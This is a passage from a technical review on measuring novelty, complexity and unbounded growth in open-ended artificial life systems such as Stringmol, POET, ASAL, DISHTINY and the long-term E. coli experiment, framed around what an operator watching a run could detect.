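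A takeover does not necessarily make a population more capable. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) divided about 524,000 32-byte programs for the Z80, an old microprocessor, among 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial for programs to evaluate. A program that got the right answers was more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to do its own copying.

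The first replicators to dominate needed all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell. High-order entropy would presumably have risen during this takeover, even as the population lost abilities. The important change for capability came later, when more compact replicators replaced the first ones. These left room for other code, and the number of solved tasks recovered and grew.

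### Logical depth and sophistication

Logical depth, a theoretical measure that Charles Bennett proposed, deals with randomness by considering roughly how long a string's shortest program takes to produce the string, instead of only the program's length. A random string is shallow because its shortest program contains the string and just prints it. A row of zeros is shallow too. A deep string has a short description but takes a long computation to produce.

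Sophistication is the length of the part of a string's shortest description that captures the string's regularities. The rest of the description supplies the details. A random string has no regularities to capture, so nearly all of its description consists of details and its sophistication is low.

Depth and sophistication are both defined for a single string, depth as a running time and sophistication as a length in bits. Neither can be computed in general, because both definitions depend on shortest programs, which no general method can find. They are useful mainly in proofs, such as undecidability results about open-ended evolution. Even if someone could compute them, they would not necessarily identify evolved things, because a long, pointless calculation can produce a deep string that does nothing.

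### Functional information

Jack Szostak proposed functional information in 2003 as a way of measuring how rare a given level of performance is. If F is the share of all possible sequences that perform a function at least that well, then

I = −log₂ F.

In the four-site example, suppose a genome works whenever it starts with 10. Four of the 16 possible genomes do, so functional information is −log₂(4/16) = 2 bits, the same as physical complexity in the middle row. If a single working genome took over the population, physical complexity would overshoot, but functional information would still be 2 bits because the calculation covers all possible genomes, not just those present.

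The BFF experiments provide a measurement on a larger scale. If one random program in 29 million is a self-replicator by the detector's standard, self-replication requires about 25 bits of functional information, out of the 512 bits in a program. Sampling soon becomes impractical for rarer functions. The Avida estimate of 49.4 instructions is mathematically the same kind of quantity, where the function is being "at least as fit as the dominant program". It implies that only about one program in 10⁷¹ would qualify. That figure had to be extrapolated from the dominant program's close relatives, so it may miss working programs with a completely different design.

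The measure's weak point is the choice of function. If the function is "be exactly 0110", only one genome in 16 qualifies, and it scores the full 4 bits however it arose. Any random string can score highly if someone defines the function to fit it afterwards. Defining the function beforehand avoids this, but then the measure can't detect an ability that nobody thought of.

### The assembly index and the dispute over compression

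The assembly index comes from chemistry, where its inventors wanted to recognise molecules that only living things are likely to make. It is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. The string ABABABAB has an index of 3, because the first step makes AB, the second joins two copies of AB to make ABAB, and the third joins two copies of ABAB. A string of eight different letters has an index of 7.

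On this measure alone, random strings would again score highly. Kempes, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory and its Relationship with Computational Complexity*, stress that the theory combines the index with copy number, the number of identical objects found. The assembly of a collection is

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N,

where aᵢ is the index of object i, nᵢ is its copy number and N is the total number of objects. An object that occurs only once adds nothing. Chance might produce one intricate object, but many identical copies suggest that some process is selecting and reproducing it.

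In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024), Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues argue that the assembly index measures nothing new. LZ compressors, the family behind ZIP files, save space by finding repeated blocks and referring back to them, and the assembly index counts reuse in much the same way. They show that the index is equivalent to the size of the smallest grammar, or set of rewriting rules, that generates the object. They also say that ordinary compressors separate organic from inorganic molecules at least as well as the index does, and that its supporters never ran the control experiments that would have revealed this. They cite work suggesting that some crystals exceed the proposed threshold for life even though they form without biology. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) makes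 the same argument and calls the index "indistinguishable" from popular compression algorithms.

Supporters reply that the two approaches have different aims. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) describes the similarity as weak and adds that, for finite data, algorithmic complexity depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of reference machine. Yet it accepts that assembly spaces correspond to formal grammars, and it uses two compression methods to calculate upper and lower bounds on a string's index. Bounds are necessary because finding the exact index takes a lot of computation. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) proves that deciding whether a string's index is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on long strings.

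The critics are largely right about what the index computes for strings. Their argument is weaker against combining the index with copy number, since compressing one object gives no information about how many copies exist. But compressing a whole population does respond to copies, as the BFF experiments showed. The theory's supporters still need to show that their combination detects selection better than such simpler methods. There is little reason yet to do the extra computation for an evolving population of programs.

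### Where novelty, complexity and adaptation come apart

The DISHTINY study by Moreno and colleagues is unusually informative because it applied several measures to the same lineage, which researchers rarely do. Its main complexity measure, the number of instructions that matter for fitness, rose from 27 to 46 between sessions 16 and 36 while the body form stayed the same.

A second measure of the same cells' complexity, "interface complexity", counts the sensor readings, outputs and messages that a cell uses to its benefit. Each cell has four processors, and the researchers swapped a signal between processors to see whether fitness fell. They swapped the signal rather than switching it off because a cell might rely on a signal being present without using its content. The two measures changed in opposite directions when the asymmetrical body form appeared in session 15. Interface complexity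 was 17, compared with 6 in the previous session's sample, while the number of instructions that mattered was 12 lower.

Adaptation followed a different pattern from complexity. Moreno and colleagues made a genome sampled from each session compete against the previous session's population, expecting it to do better. It won clearly in 57 of 100 cases and lost clearly in 20, with no significant difference in the other 23. Unlucky sampling does not fully explain the losses, because entire populations lost to their predecessors in 16 cases.

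Part of the explanation is that the contests between populations left out a second, unrelated strain, which the simulation maintained alongside the one under study. When the researchers added this strain to the contests, the number of clear losses fell to six or fewer. Some of that drop came from the test becoming less sensitive, but in four sessions a clear loss turned into a clear win. Those populations had apparently adapted to living with the other strain, and testing them without it made the adaptation look like a decline. The complexity counts also came from tests without the second strain, so they may have missed instructions that were useful only in its presence.

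All this comes from one population, so it proves that novelty, complexity and adaptation can separate, but not how often they do.

### Hintze's simple model and Taylor's reply

If complexity is hard to pin down, a system might satisfy every stated requirement for open-endedness and still be dull. Arend Hintze made this point in 2019 with the simple model that led Packard and colleagues to keep the word "interesting". Each agent starts in the middle of a grid and follows a path written in its genome, a list of the commands left, right and forward. It earns points for every square it crosses, but a square is worth less the more agents cross it, so agents do best by taking paths that others don't.

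Hintze measured the complexity of the genomes by their compressed size, which grew exponentially. Diversity, measured by the number of edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another, also grew exponentially. Hintze claimed that the model met all the requirements proposed in several earlier papers, although its behaviour was plainly underwhelming. He concluded that researchers should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake and work out better definitions of complexity and diversity, and that open-endedness might then follow naturally.

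Taylor, in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, agrees that better definitions would help but rejects the rest. Tierra puzzled researchers because it stopped innovating, not because it lacked complexity, so a system that reaches some agreed level of complexity would not solve that puzzle. Taylor also thinks Hintze misread some of the requirements, including Taylor's own.

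The reply's main point is that exploring a space of possibilities differs from enlarging it. Hintze's agents can explore indefinitely because each agent's success depends on the changing movements of the others. But a gene for "left" always means "left", and the model has no physics through which a sequence of commands could acquire a new effect. No agent can therefore reach what Taylor calls a "door-opening" state, one that makes new kinds of behaviour possible.

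Taylor is more convincing about what the field should study, but Hintze's criticism of the measures stands. Compressed size can rise just because paths get longer and more irregular, and it doesn't distinguish ingenious paths from aimless ones. It would also give no special weight to a door-opening change, which might be a single mutation that barely alters the file size. Such a mutation would matter far more to an operator than another thousand irregular paths.

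## Novelty relative to an observer or a model

We can recognise a door-opening mutation, or anything else, as new only by comparing it with something. Depending on the measure of novelty, this reference may be a list of components, an archive of past behaviour, an observer that learns to predict the system, or a large AI model's representations of its inputs. The choice matters because a measure will miss any change that its reference cannot represent, however important the change is.

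### A list of components

Bedau and colleagues admitted in 1998 that evolutionary activity statistics do not directly detect new kinds of components, and they called this the emergence problem. Ackley later raised the same weakness at York.

Bedau and colleagues gave several reasons why the problem might not be serious in practice. For the fossil record, later analysis has already identified the relevant components. Researchers usually understand artificial systems well enough to choose sensible components. Major innovations should also leave traces at more than one level, so a count of cell types would show a burst of activity when multicellular life began. Echo showed no such burst, which they took as a sign that it was probably not producing higher-level adaptations.

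Later analysis cannot help someone watching a run in progress. The second reason was fair for Echo but would be harder to defend for Geb, whose later agents Channon could not interpret. Flow-Lenia's largest worlds produced new structures while their corrected activity fell, which counts against the plausible idea that innovations leave traces at several levels. An operator who saw even a clear burst would learn only that something had happened.

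### Banzhaf's three kinds of novelty

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, argue that novelty makes sense only relative to a model of the system. They also use a meta-model, the set of concepts available for building the model. If the model is a map, the meta-model is the key that explains the symbols. They classify a change by how much of the model and meta-model a researcher must revise to describe it.

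| Kind of novelty | What has to change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Only values within the model | A finch's beak gets longer; a population shrinks |
| Innovation | The model | A new species joins an ecosystem; a company starts selling a new product |
| Emergence | The meta-model | Single cells form the first multicellular organisms; sexual recombination begins |

*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* reports that later work renamed emergence "transformation". On this account, a system is open-ended if it continually produces innovation or emergence. Variation alone does not qualify because, as Taylor argued against Hintze, it explores a space without enlarging it. Exploring the space an innovation adds is also variation, so the system has to keep innovating.

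Emergence is bound to be rare. The first multicellular organism adds a new level to the description, but later kinds are only innovations at that level. Higher levels also need more material. If every entity consists of ten entities from the level below, one entity at the sixth level contains a million basic parts, and a simulation with a million parts has room for only one. Banzhaf and colleagues ask whether it might be enough for a system to produce a certain number of emergent events, since perhaps no physical system can produce them forever.

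Whether an event counts as variation or innovation depends on the researcher's model, so two researchers can classify the same event differently without either being wrong. A species splitting in two is an innovation if the model contains only the original species, but not if it already includes both descendants. An extinction is variation if the researcher records it as a population falling to zero, and innovation if the researcher removes the species from the model.

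Defining novelty relative to a model is inconvenient for comparing systems but suits an operator quite well, because a run's intended scope is itself a model of what the run can do. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish scientific models, which are wrong if they disagree with nature, from engineering models such as the design of a bridge, where a disagreement means that the bridge is wrong. An operator who sees unexpected behaviour may have to take both views, correcting the run and admitting that the model was incomplete.

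The three kinds of change are not ranked by how worrying they are. If agents that normally send ten messages a day begin sending a million, only the value of a variable has changed, but the operator may not have prepared for that.

### What happened in Stringmol

Stringmol illustrates what it is like to study a system that keeps changing in ways the researcher's model does not cover. In this simulated chemistry, the molecules are short programs written as strings of symbols. When two strings bind, they run as a single program, and control can pass from one to the other. The hand-written ancestor has 65 symbols and copies whatever string it binds to, with occasional errors. Strings decay at random, so a species disappears unless other strings keep copying it.

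In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) ran Stringmol 20 times on a grid where strings could react only with their neighbours. Parasites appeared almost immediately. They were short, so replicators copied them quickly, but they copied nothing in return. Twelve populations died out and eight survived for two million time steps.

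The population and the number of species generally grew in the surviving runs, which suggested that replication was becoming more efficient. Shorter or faster programs did not seem to explain this. Average length fell at first in all but one run, but reactions took about as long as before, and in the second half of the runs both length and reaction time mostly increased. Hickinbotham and colleagues had to follow the common programs instruction by instruction to find the cause.

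In the run described in most detail, the replicators had evolved to overwrite themselves with their own code before copying their partners. This "self-scan" added the same delay to every copy, which reduced the advantage that parasites gained from being short. It also roughly doubled the mutation rate in these reactions, because each overwritten symbol was another chance for an error.

Later replicators handed control to their partner and started copying only if the partner handed it back. Short parasites lacked the instruction to return control. New parasites that had it soon appeared, because they came from damaged replicators rather than from the old parasites. The replicators then evolved further checks, until only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. Once parasites were rare, the checks' drawbacks outweighed their benefits, so replicators lost them and parasites returned.

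None of these strategies is visible in a graph of population size or species numbers. Channon and colleagues describe a later study in which Stepney and Hickinbotham began with generic measures, chiefly the measure of spread also used in Flow-Lenia, and then turned to measures designed for particular innovations in Stringmol. Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that any analysis of an open-ended system will need both stages.

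### Defining a parasite after meeting one

The second stage is harder than it sounds. Stepney and Hickinbotham (2021), in *What is a Parasite?*, explain that they could at first label every string as a replicator, a parasite or "other". The labels stopped working when a string could be a parasite with one partner and a replicator with another. They therefore redefined parasitism as a property of a pair of strings:

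parasitic(P, R) = repl(R, P) and not repl(P, R).

Here repl(R, P) means that R replicates P, so there are more copies of P after the reaction than before. The definition does not depend on which string contains the copying code, because evolved programs often switch between the two strings. P is parasitic on R if R replicates P but P does not replicate R.

Watching a run cannot establish the second half of the definition, since a mutation or a lack of free space nearby may have stopped P from replicating R. The analysis software therefore tests each pair separately, with mutation switched off, binding guaranteed and space always available.

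Other definitions describe abilities that nobody had designed. Strings in Stringmol cannot move around the grid, but some reactions destroy or alter a string and write a copy of the original in a neighbouring cell, which in effect moves it. Stepney and Hickinbotham call this a "jumper" reaction. In some runs, pairs of strings that could not copy themselves survived by copying each other. An earlier paper, *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2020), reports that Stringmol produces all three of Banzhaf's kinds of novelty. The strings can exploit some of these novelties, while others are visible only to an outside observer.

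Stepney and Hickinbotham conclude that nobody can write all the necessary definitions in advance. An operator could still use a generic measure to decide when to look more closely, and then write a specific test to catch the same behaviour next time, though that test would come too late for the first occurrence.

### An archive of past behaviour

An archive removes the need to list every behaviour beforehand. Novelty search, an evolutionary method that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, rewards individuals for behaving differently from earlier ones instead of for approaching a goal. The researcher chooses a way of describing behaviour in numbers, such as where a robot ends up in a maze. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

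ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on.

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 3 and 8 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 4 metres is 1 metre from its nearest neighbour and 2 metres from the next, so its novelty is the mean, 1.5. One that stops at 12 metres scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. After that robot enters the archive, another that stops in the same place scores only (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

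The MODES novelty count also depends on the system's history, but only on whether a component has persisted before. The distance score can distinguish a slight variation from a large departure, but only along the dimensions the researcher chose. If the researcher measures only position, a robot that reaches the 3-metre mark by breaking through a wall scores the same as one that walked there.

Random behaviour can earn a high score. A robot with motors noisy enough to send it somewhere different every time will look inventive until the archive fills up. If the description of behaviour is unbounded, robots can also keep scoring forever by travelling a little further each time. This is the same problem as in Channon's example of the lengthening bit strings.

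### Counting challenges that are new and solvable

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, avoids part of this problem by requiring novelty to be useful. It evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that learn to cross them. Each new course is a mutated version of an old one, and POET regularly tries agents on courses other than their own. What an agent learns on one course can later help it on another, so POET sometimes solves courses that direct training cannot. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) treat POET as one of their main examples of an open-ended system in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*.

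Rui Wang and colleagues introduced a measure for such systems in *Enhanced POET* (2020). They called it ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents that the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
- Some agent later solves it, by scoring above a fixed threshold.

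The archive of agents prevents the system from raising its score by relearning what it has forgotten. Suppose a run creates 100 courses, of which 40 are too easy, 30 are too hard and 30 are suitable. If agents eventually solve 24 of the suitable ones, ANNECS is 24, and creating thousands of impossible courses would not raise it.

The original POET's ANNECS count at first rose about as fast as Enhanced POET's, but then levelled off, while Enhanced POET's kept rising throughout the experiment. The original described each course with a small set of numbers, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps. Enhanced POET drew the terrain with small neural networks that could grow. The comparison shows that ANNECS can detect when a system is running out of challenges. It also fits the view of Hughes and colleagues that POET is mainly limited by the way it describes environments, since POET must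 stop once an agent can solve every terrain it can describe.

Noise is less likely to inflate ANNECS than a distance score, because agents have to solve the environments the system creates. But ANNECS can still rise through trivial changes. If the terrain generator keeps making the same gap slightly wider and agents keep learning to jump slightly further, each wider gap may count as a new environment. ANNECS also doesn't measure how agents solve a course, so exploiting an error in the physics simulator counts the same as walking. An ability that never helps with any course doesn't affect the count.

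### An observer that learns

Hughes and colleagues try to define open-endedness for any system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as organisms, research papers or successive versions of an AI agent. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and predicts the artifact at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in what the system produces.

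A system is novel if, however much the observer has already seen, there is always something harder to predict further ahead:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more of the past always improves the prediction of a given artifact:

for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. In this simple example, the expected loss equals the number of steps between the last artifact seen and the one predicted:

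| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The losses rise from left to right, as novelty requires, and fall from top to bottom, as learnability requires.

An earlier definition by Olivier Sigaud and colleagues required only that a process keep producing things that are new to its observer. Hughes and colleagues define "new" as hard to predict, and add learnability to exclude novelty that the observer can never make sense of. In their definition, the observer's loss function determines which features are worth predicting, so they don't need a separate term for what is interesting. For example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers will try to learn from the methods and ignore the fonts.

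### Testing the definition

Several simple systems show what the two inequalities do and do not exclude.

| System | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Television noise | No | Only at first |
| Television switching to unrelated channels | Possibly | No |
| Repeating sequence | No | Only at first |
| System too hard for its observer | Possibly | No |
| Random walk | Yes | Yes |

Television noise is the standard counterexample to measures based on surprise, because nobody can predict the next frame. Once an observer has learned the distribution of the noise, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the noise fails the novelty condition. If someone keeps switching the television to channels with arbitrary new distributions, the observer may keep being surprised. But the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the system is not learnable.

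An observer that has recognised the pattern in a repeating sequence such as A, B, C, A, B, C makes no errors. Later items are no harder to predict, so the sequence is not novel to it, and more history cannot reduce its loss, which is already zero. An observer that has not noticed the pattern and makes the same guess for every future item will not find the sequence novel either, because its loss can take at most three values and so cannot keep rising.

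A system can fail to count as open-ended because its observer is too weak. Hughes and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaZero, whose play eventually becomes so unusual that average players can no longer improve by studying it. For them, it is no longer learnable, though experts can follow it for longer. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy, by contrast, would never find AlphaZero novel if it judged each version only by how often it won against that strategy.

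The observer's memory also matters, because more history no longer guarantees better predictions once the observer starts to forget it. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopaedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and an article on the chain rule makes little sense to a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is.

A system judged "not open-ended" may therefore have stalled, be producing noise, or have become too advanced for the observer. An operator can recognise a stalled system by its low prediction errors. Noise and incomprehensible progress are much harder to tell apart, because both can leave the observer with large errors that more data does not reduce. A stronger observer might find a pattern where a weaker one saw noise, which is one reason Hughes and colleagues regard human understanding as a safety issue as well as a scientific one.

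### Why a random walk passes

The definition handles independent noise well, but not noise that accumulates. In a random walk, a counter moves one step left or right along a line after each toss of a fair coin. The best prediction of its later position is its current position, and the expected squared error equals the number of tosses in between. These are the losses in the example above, so the random walk satisfies both inequalities, though nobody would call it open-ended.

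This is a serious gap for anyone applying the definition to evolution, because changes also accumulate under drift. A population under neutral mutation moves away from its starting point in much the same way, at least until it runs out of new states to reach. Its distant future is harder to predict than its near future, and recent data improve predictions more than old data do. An observer could therefore judge the population open-ended even though selection has contributed nothing.

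A possible remedy is to subtract an estimate of the unavoidable randomness from the loss, which Hughes and colleagues suggest, in another context, may help in practice. This would remove the random walk's entire loss, since all its errors come from coin tosses. The correction seems essential for evolving systems, and a neutral shadow would be one way to estimate the randomness.

### Using a learning observer

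An operator can apply the definition by training a model to predict a run's output and saving frozen copies of the model at regular intervals. If a frozen copy predicts later output less and less accurately, the system is producing novelty relative to that copy. If later copies predict the same artifact better than earlier ones did, the system is learnable. Hughes and colleagues also suggest having people or language models judge novelty and learnability.

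Both conditions refer to expected losses, which Hughes and colleagues would estimate by averaging over identical copies of the system. A researcher who can run the system only once has one outcome for each time, and so cannot take this average. Hughes and colleagues concede that requiring every extra observation to help is strict, and they offer a weaker version in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise.

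Practical observers also have limited time. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off.

Meeting the conditions also does not show that a system has explored its possibilities thoroughly. Researchers have beaten reimplementations of AlphaZero with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can therefore make steady, understandable progress and still have large undiscovered weaknesses.

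Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham's doubts about quantifying open-endedness. They argue that researchers can test open-endedness by experiment once they fix the observer. A learning observer avoids part of the emergence problem because it can adapt to patterns that nobody listed. But researchers still have to decide which artifacts to record and which errors to count. An observer of Stringmol that received only population sizes could never learn to detect the self-scan. Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection therefore still applies to the choice of data, even if it no longer applies to the list of components.

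### A foundation model's representation

Researchers can use a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, instead of training an observer from scratch. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) introduces a method called ASAL, which uses CLIP as the observer. CLIP was trained on images and their descriptions from the internet. It converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to images with similar content. The paper notes that an earlier system needed people to choose what was interesting before its evolution became open-ended. This suggests that open-endedness may depend on novelty in a particular representation, such as the one people use.

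ASAL takes pictures of a simulation at different times and embeds each one. It then finds the most similar earlier picture. If z_T is the embedding of the picture at time T, the contribution of that picture is

1 − (the largest similarity between z_T and any earlier embedding).

ASAL averages these contributions over the run and searches for simulations with a high average. Suppose the fourth picture has similarities of 0.70, 0.95 and 0.80 to the first three. Only the closest match, 0.95, counts, so the picture contributes 0.05. This is essentially the novelty search score with k = 1, using the simulation's own past as the archive and CLIP to describe the behaviour.

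One test used cellular automata similar to Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell turns on or off depending on its current state and how many of its neighbours are on. ASAL scored all 262,144 possible rules of this type. The Game of Life, which people have admired for decades for its variety, ranked in the top 5%. This is encouraging because CLIP was not given the rules, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules, so the result shows only rough agreement with human taste.

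Television noise should score low, because CLIP gives similar embeddings to different frames of static. But the score measures only appearance, so a simulation that slowly changed from one familiar-looking picture to another could score high even if the changes had no effect on what its creatures could do. A new ability that left the picture unchanged would not raise the score.

A fixed representation can also hold only a limited number of clearly different pictures. CLIP's embeddings all have the same number of dimensions, and ASAL compares only their directions. Only a finite number of directions can differ from one another by more than a given amount, so in a long enough run almost every picture must resemble an earlier one. The average score must therefore fall towards zero, whatever the system is doing. This limit hardly matters for short simulations, but it prevents ASAL from recognising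 endless novelty, even though ASAL can rank systems by how much they vary.

### Representations that change with the search

ASAL++, a 2025 successor to ASAL, adds a second foundation model that generates new targets for the search. The model is given the history of a simulation in Lenia, the cellular automaton on which Flow-Lenia is based, and describes a new target in words. ASAL++ then searches for a simulation that matches the description. Pursuing one new target at a time produced more visual novelty, while matching the whole sequence of targets produced more coherent developments. Because the targets come from a model trained on human data, the method favours novelty that people can describe.

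*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) measures the diversity of Lenia patterns in a representation learned by a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct the original from them. Such a network can learn distinctions specific to Lenia that a model trained on photographs might miss.

Adapting a representation to the system makes novelty scores from different points in a run harder to compare. If researchers retrain the network during a run, the measured distance between two old patterns can change, so a rise in novelty might come from the retraining rather than the system. An operator could check this by keeping the old network and scoring new patterns with both versions, but the old version may be unable to represent the features that made retraining necessary.

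For populations of programs, an operator would probably embed code or written descriptions of behaviour instead of pictures, and similar limits would apply. Renaming every variable might change a program's embedding a lot without changing what the program does, while a one-line edit that lets it delete files might barely change the embedding.

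## Deciding from a finite run whether growth is bounded

Most of these measures produce a curve, but the data from a finite run alone can't show whether it will keep rising. However long the run, its measurements are consistent both with growth that continues forever and with growth that stops just after recording ends. A flat curve is also inconclusive, because growth can resume, as it did when Tierra's programs suddenly lengthened after a long stasis.

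### The 1998 definition

Bedau and colleagues put a formal definition of "unbounded" in an appendix. A quantity f is unbounded if

lim (t → ∞) [highest value of f up to time t] / t > 0.

Temporary falls, such as mass extinctions, do not matter because the formula uses the highest value so far. Similarly, new activity counts as "positive" only if its average over the whole run stays above zero in the limit.

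Dividing by t makes the definition much stricter than the word's everyday meaning. The table lists three quantities that grow forever, with the ratio in brackets.

| Quantity | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t/100 | 1 (0.01) | 100 (0.01) | 10,000 (0.01) |
| √t | 10 (0.1) | 100 (0.01) | 1,000 (0.001) |
| log₂ t | 6.6 (0.066) | 13.3 (0.0013) | 19.9 (0.00002) |

Only t/100 is unbounded by this definition. The other two will eventually pass any number, but their ratios shrink towards zero, so they count as bounded. At t = 10,000, t/100 and √t have the same value and the same ratio, so a single reading at that moment would not be enough to tell them apart.

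The threshold suits activity counters, because the counter of a component that never dies rises in proportion to time. It suits diversity less well, because it would put the biosphere in the same class as Echo if the number of fossil families had grown as the square root of time. An operator has even less reason to adopt it, since a system whose list of capabilities grows only logarithmically can still gain capabilities outside its intended scope.

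Nobody can calculate a limit from finite data, so Bedau and colleagues read the trends off their graphs. They say a system must be observed long enough to reveal its long-term trends, but give no rule for how long that is.

### Two curves for the same bacteria

Comparing how well different curves fit the data is more systematic than judging a plateau by eye, and the long-running *E. coli* experiment is the best example. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the limited glucose allows about 6.6 generations of growth. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later revive old bacteria to compete with newer ones. Fitness is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates.

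Average fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Two formulas describe this well, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

- the hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007 × t/(t + 4,431);
- the power law, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950.

The hyperbola cannot exceed 1.7007. The power law has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that fitness would reach only about 2.25 after a million generations and 4.3 after a billion. Under the 1998 definition, the power law also counts as bounded.

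Over the first 50,000 generations, the curves are hard to tell apart. In slides for a talk, Lenski gives their correlations with average fitness as 0.969 and 0.981. At generation 40,000, the two curves differ by less than 2%.

Testing predictions is a better way to distinguish the power law from the hyperbola. Researchers fitted both formulas to the first 20,000 generations alone and compared the forecasts with the fitness measured later. The power law's forecasts were accurate, while the hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement.

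Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested the curves on 10,000 further generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions, using samples of nine populations from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The samples competed against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the original ancestor, because small differences are easier to measure between closely matched competitors.

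| Generations | Gain predicted by the hyperbola | Gain predicted by the power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000–60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000–60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The hyperbola clearly fails. The power law does much better, though it also predicted too small a gain over the full interval, and the shortfall was just statistically significant (p = 0.035). The slowdown it predicts between the two halves of the interval did not appear either, but nine populations are too few to draw a strong conclusion from that.

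These results rule out a ceiling at about 1.70, but not a higher one that the bacteria approach more slowly. Lenski and colleagues cautiously conclude that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time".

A theory that explains the curve's shape would give more reason to trust the curve beyond the data. One model derives the power law from two known effects: beneficial mutations in different lineages compete with each other, and each mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit. The model correctly predicted that populations with raised mutation rates would improve faster. But a good fit to the fitness curve is weak support for any particular mechanism. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve alone does little to distinguish between competing models, including some in which mutations do not directly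 affect each other's benefits.

The answer could also depend on how researchers define fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares two common definitions. Both use the logarithm of the factor by which each competitor's population grows in one growth cycle. Fitness per cycle is the evolved strain's logarithm minus the ancestor's, and fitness per generation is the ratio of the two, minus 1. If the logarithms are 6 for the evolved strain and 4 for the ancestor, fitness is 2 per cycle and 0.5 per generation. If they later fall to 5 and 3, fitness per cycle is still 2, but fitness per generation rises to 0.67.

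Fink and Manhart simulated a hypothetical case in which fitness per cycle levelled off early while fitness per generation kept rising. When they reanalysed the real *E. coli* data, they found the same long-term trend with both definitions, so the main result holds. But the ranking of the twelve populations differed between the definitions at almost every time point, and so did the population that was fittest overall.

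An operator could use the same method by fitting several curves to the early part of a run and keeping whichever best predicts the next part. That curve gives a reasonable forecast of the trend about as far ahead as it has been tested, but it doesn't predict what the population will be able to do. Lenski and colleagues had to leave three populations out of their competitions because the standard test no longer worked on them. The fitness curve therefore omits the experiment's most striking novelty, the ability to feed on citrate, which evolved in one of those three populations.

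### Raising the physical limits

Diversity must eventually stop growing in any finite world, as it did in Echo, so David Ackley's idea of indefinite scalability concerns whether the ceiling can be raised. When growth stops, the researcher raises the system's physical limits, such as memory or population size, and runs it again. The system is indefinitely scalable if each large enough increase leads to a higher ceiling, with no known point at which this stops.

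Channon, in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, tested this by varying two limits. The world's sides ranged from 10 to 80 squares long, which allowed between 100 and 6,400 agents, and the maximum number of neurons per agent ranged from 20 to 160. Channon ran every combination 20 times, and some runs took years. The measure of an agent's complexity was the number of different genes involved in growing its neural network.

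Raising either limit alone appeared to lead to a fixed ceiling. When Channon raised both together, the most complex agents kept becoming more complex, so Geb is indefinitely scalable as far as anyone has tested it. The growth was only logarithmic, however. If both limits are s times their smallest values, Channon's fitted formula for the maximum number of active genes is

10.17 + 1.87 × log₂ s.

Each doubling therefore adds fewer than two genes. The largest worlds tested had s = 8, for which the formula gives about 16 genes. With s = 8 million, the world would have room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, and the most complex would have about 53 active genes. Mice, humans and the worm *C. elegans* each have about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

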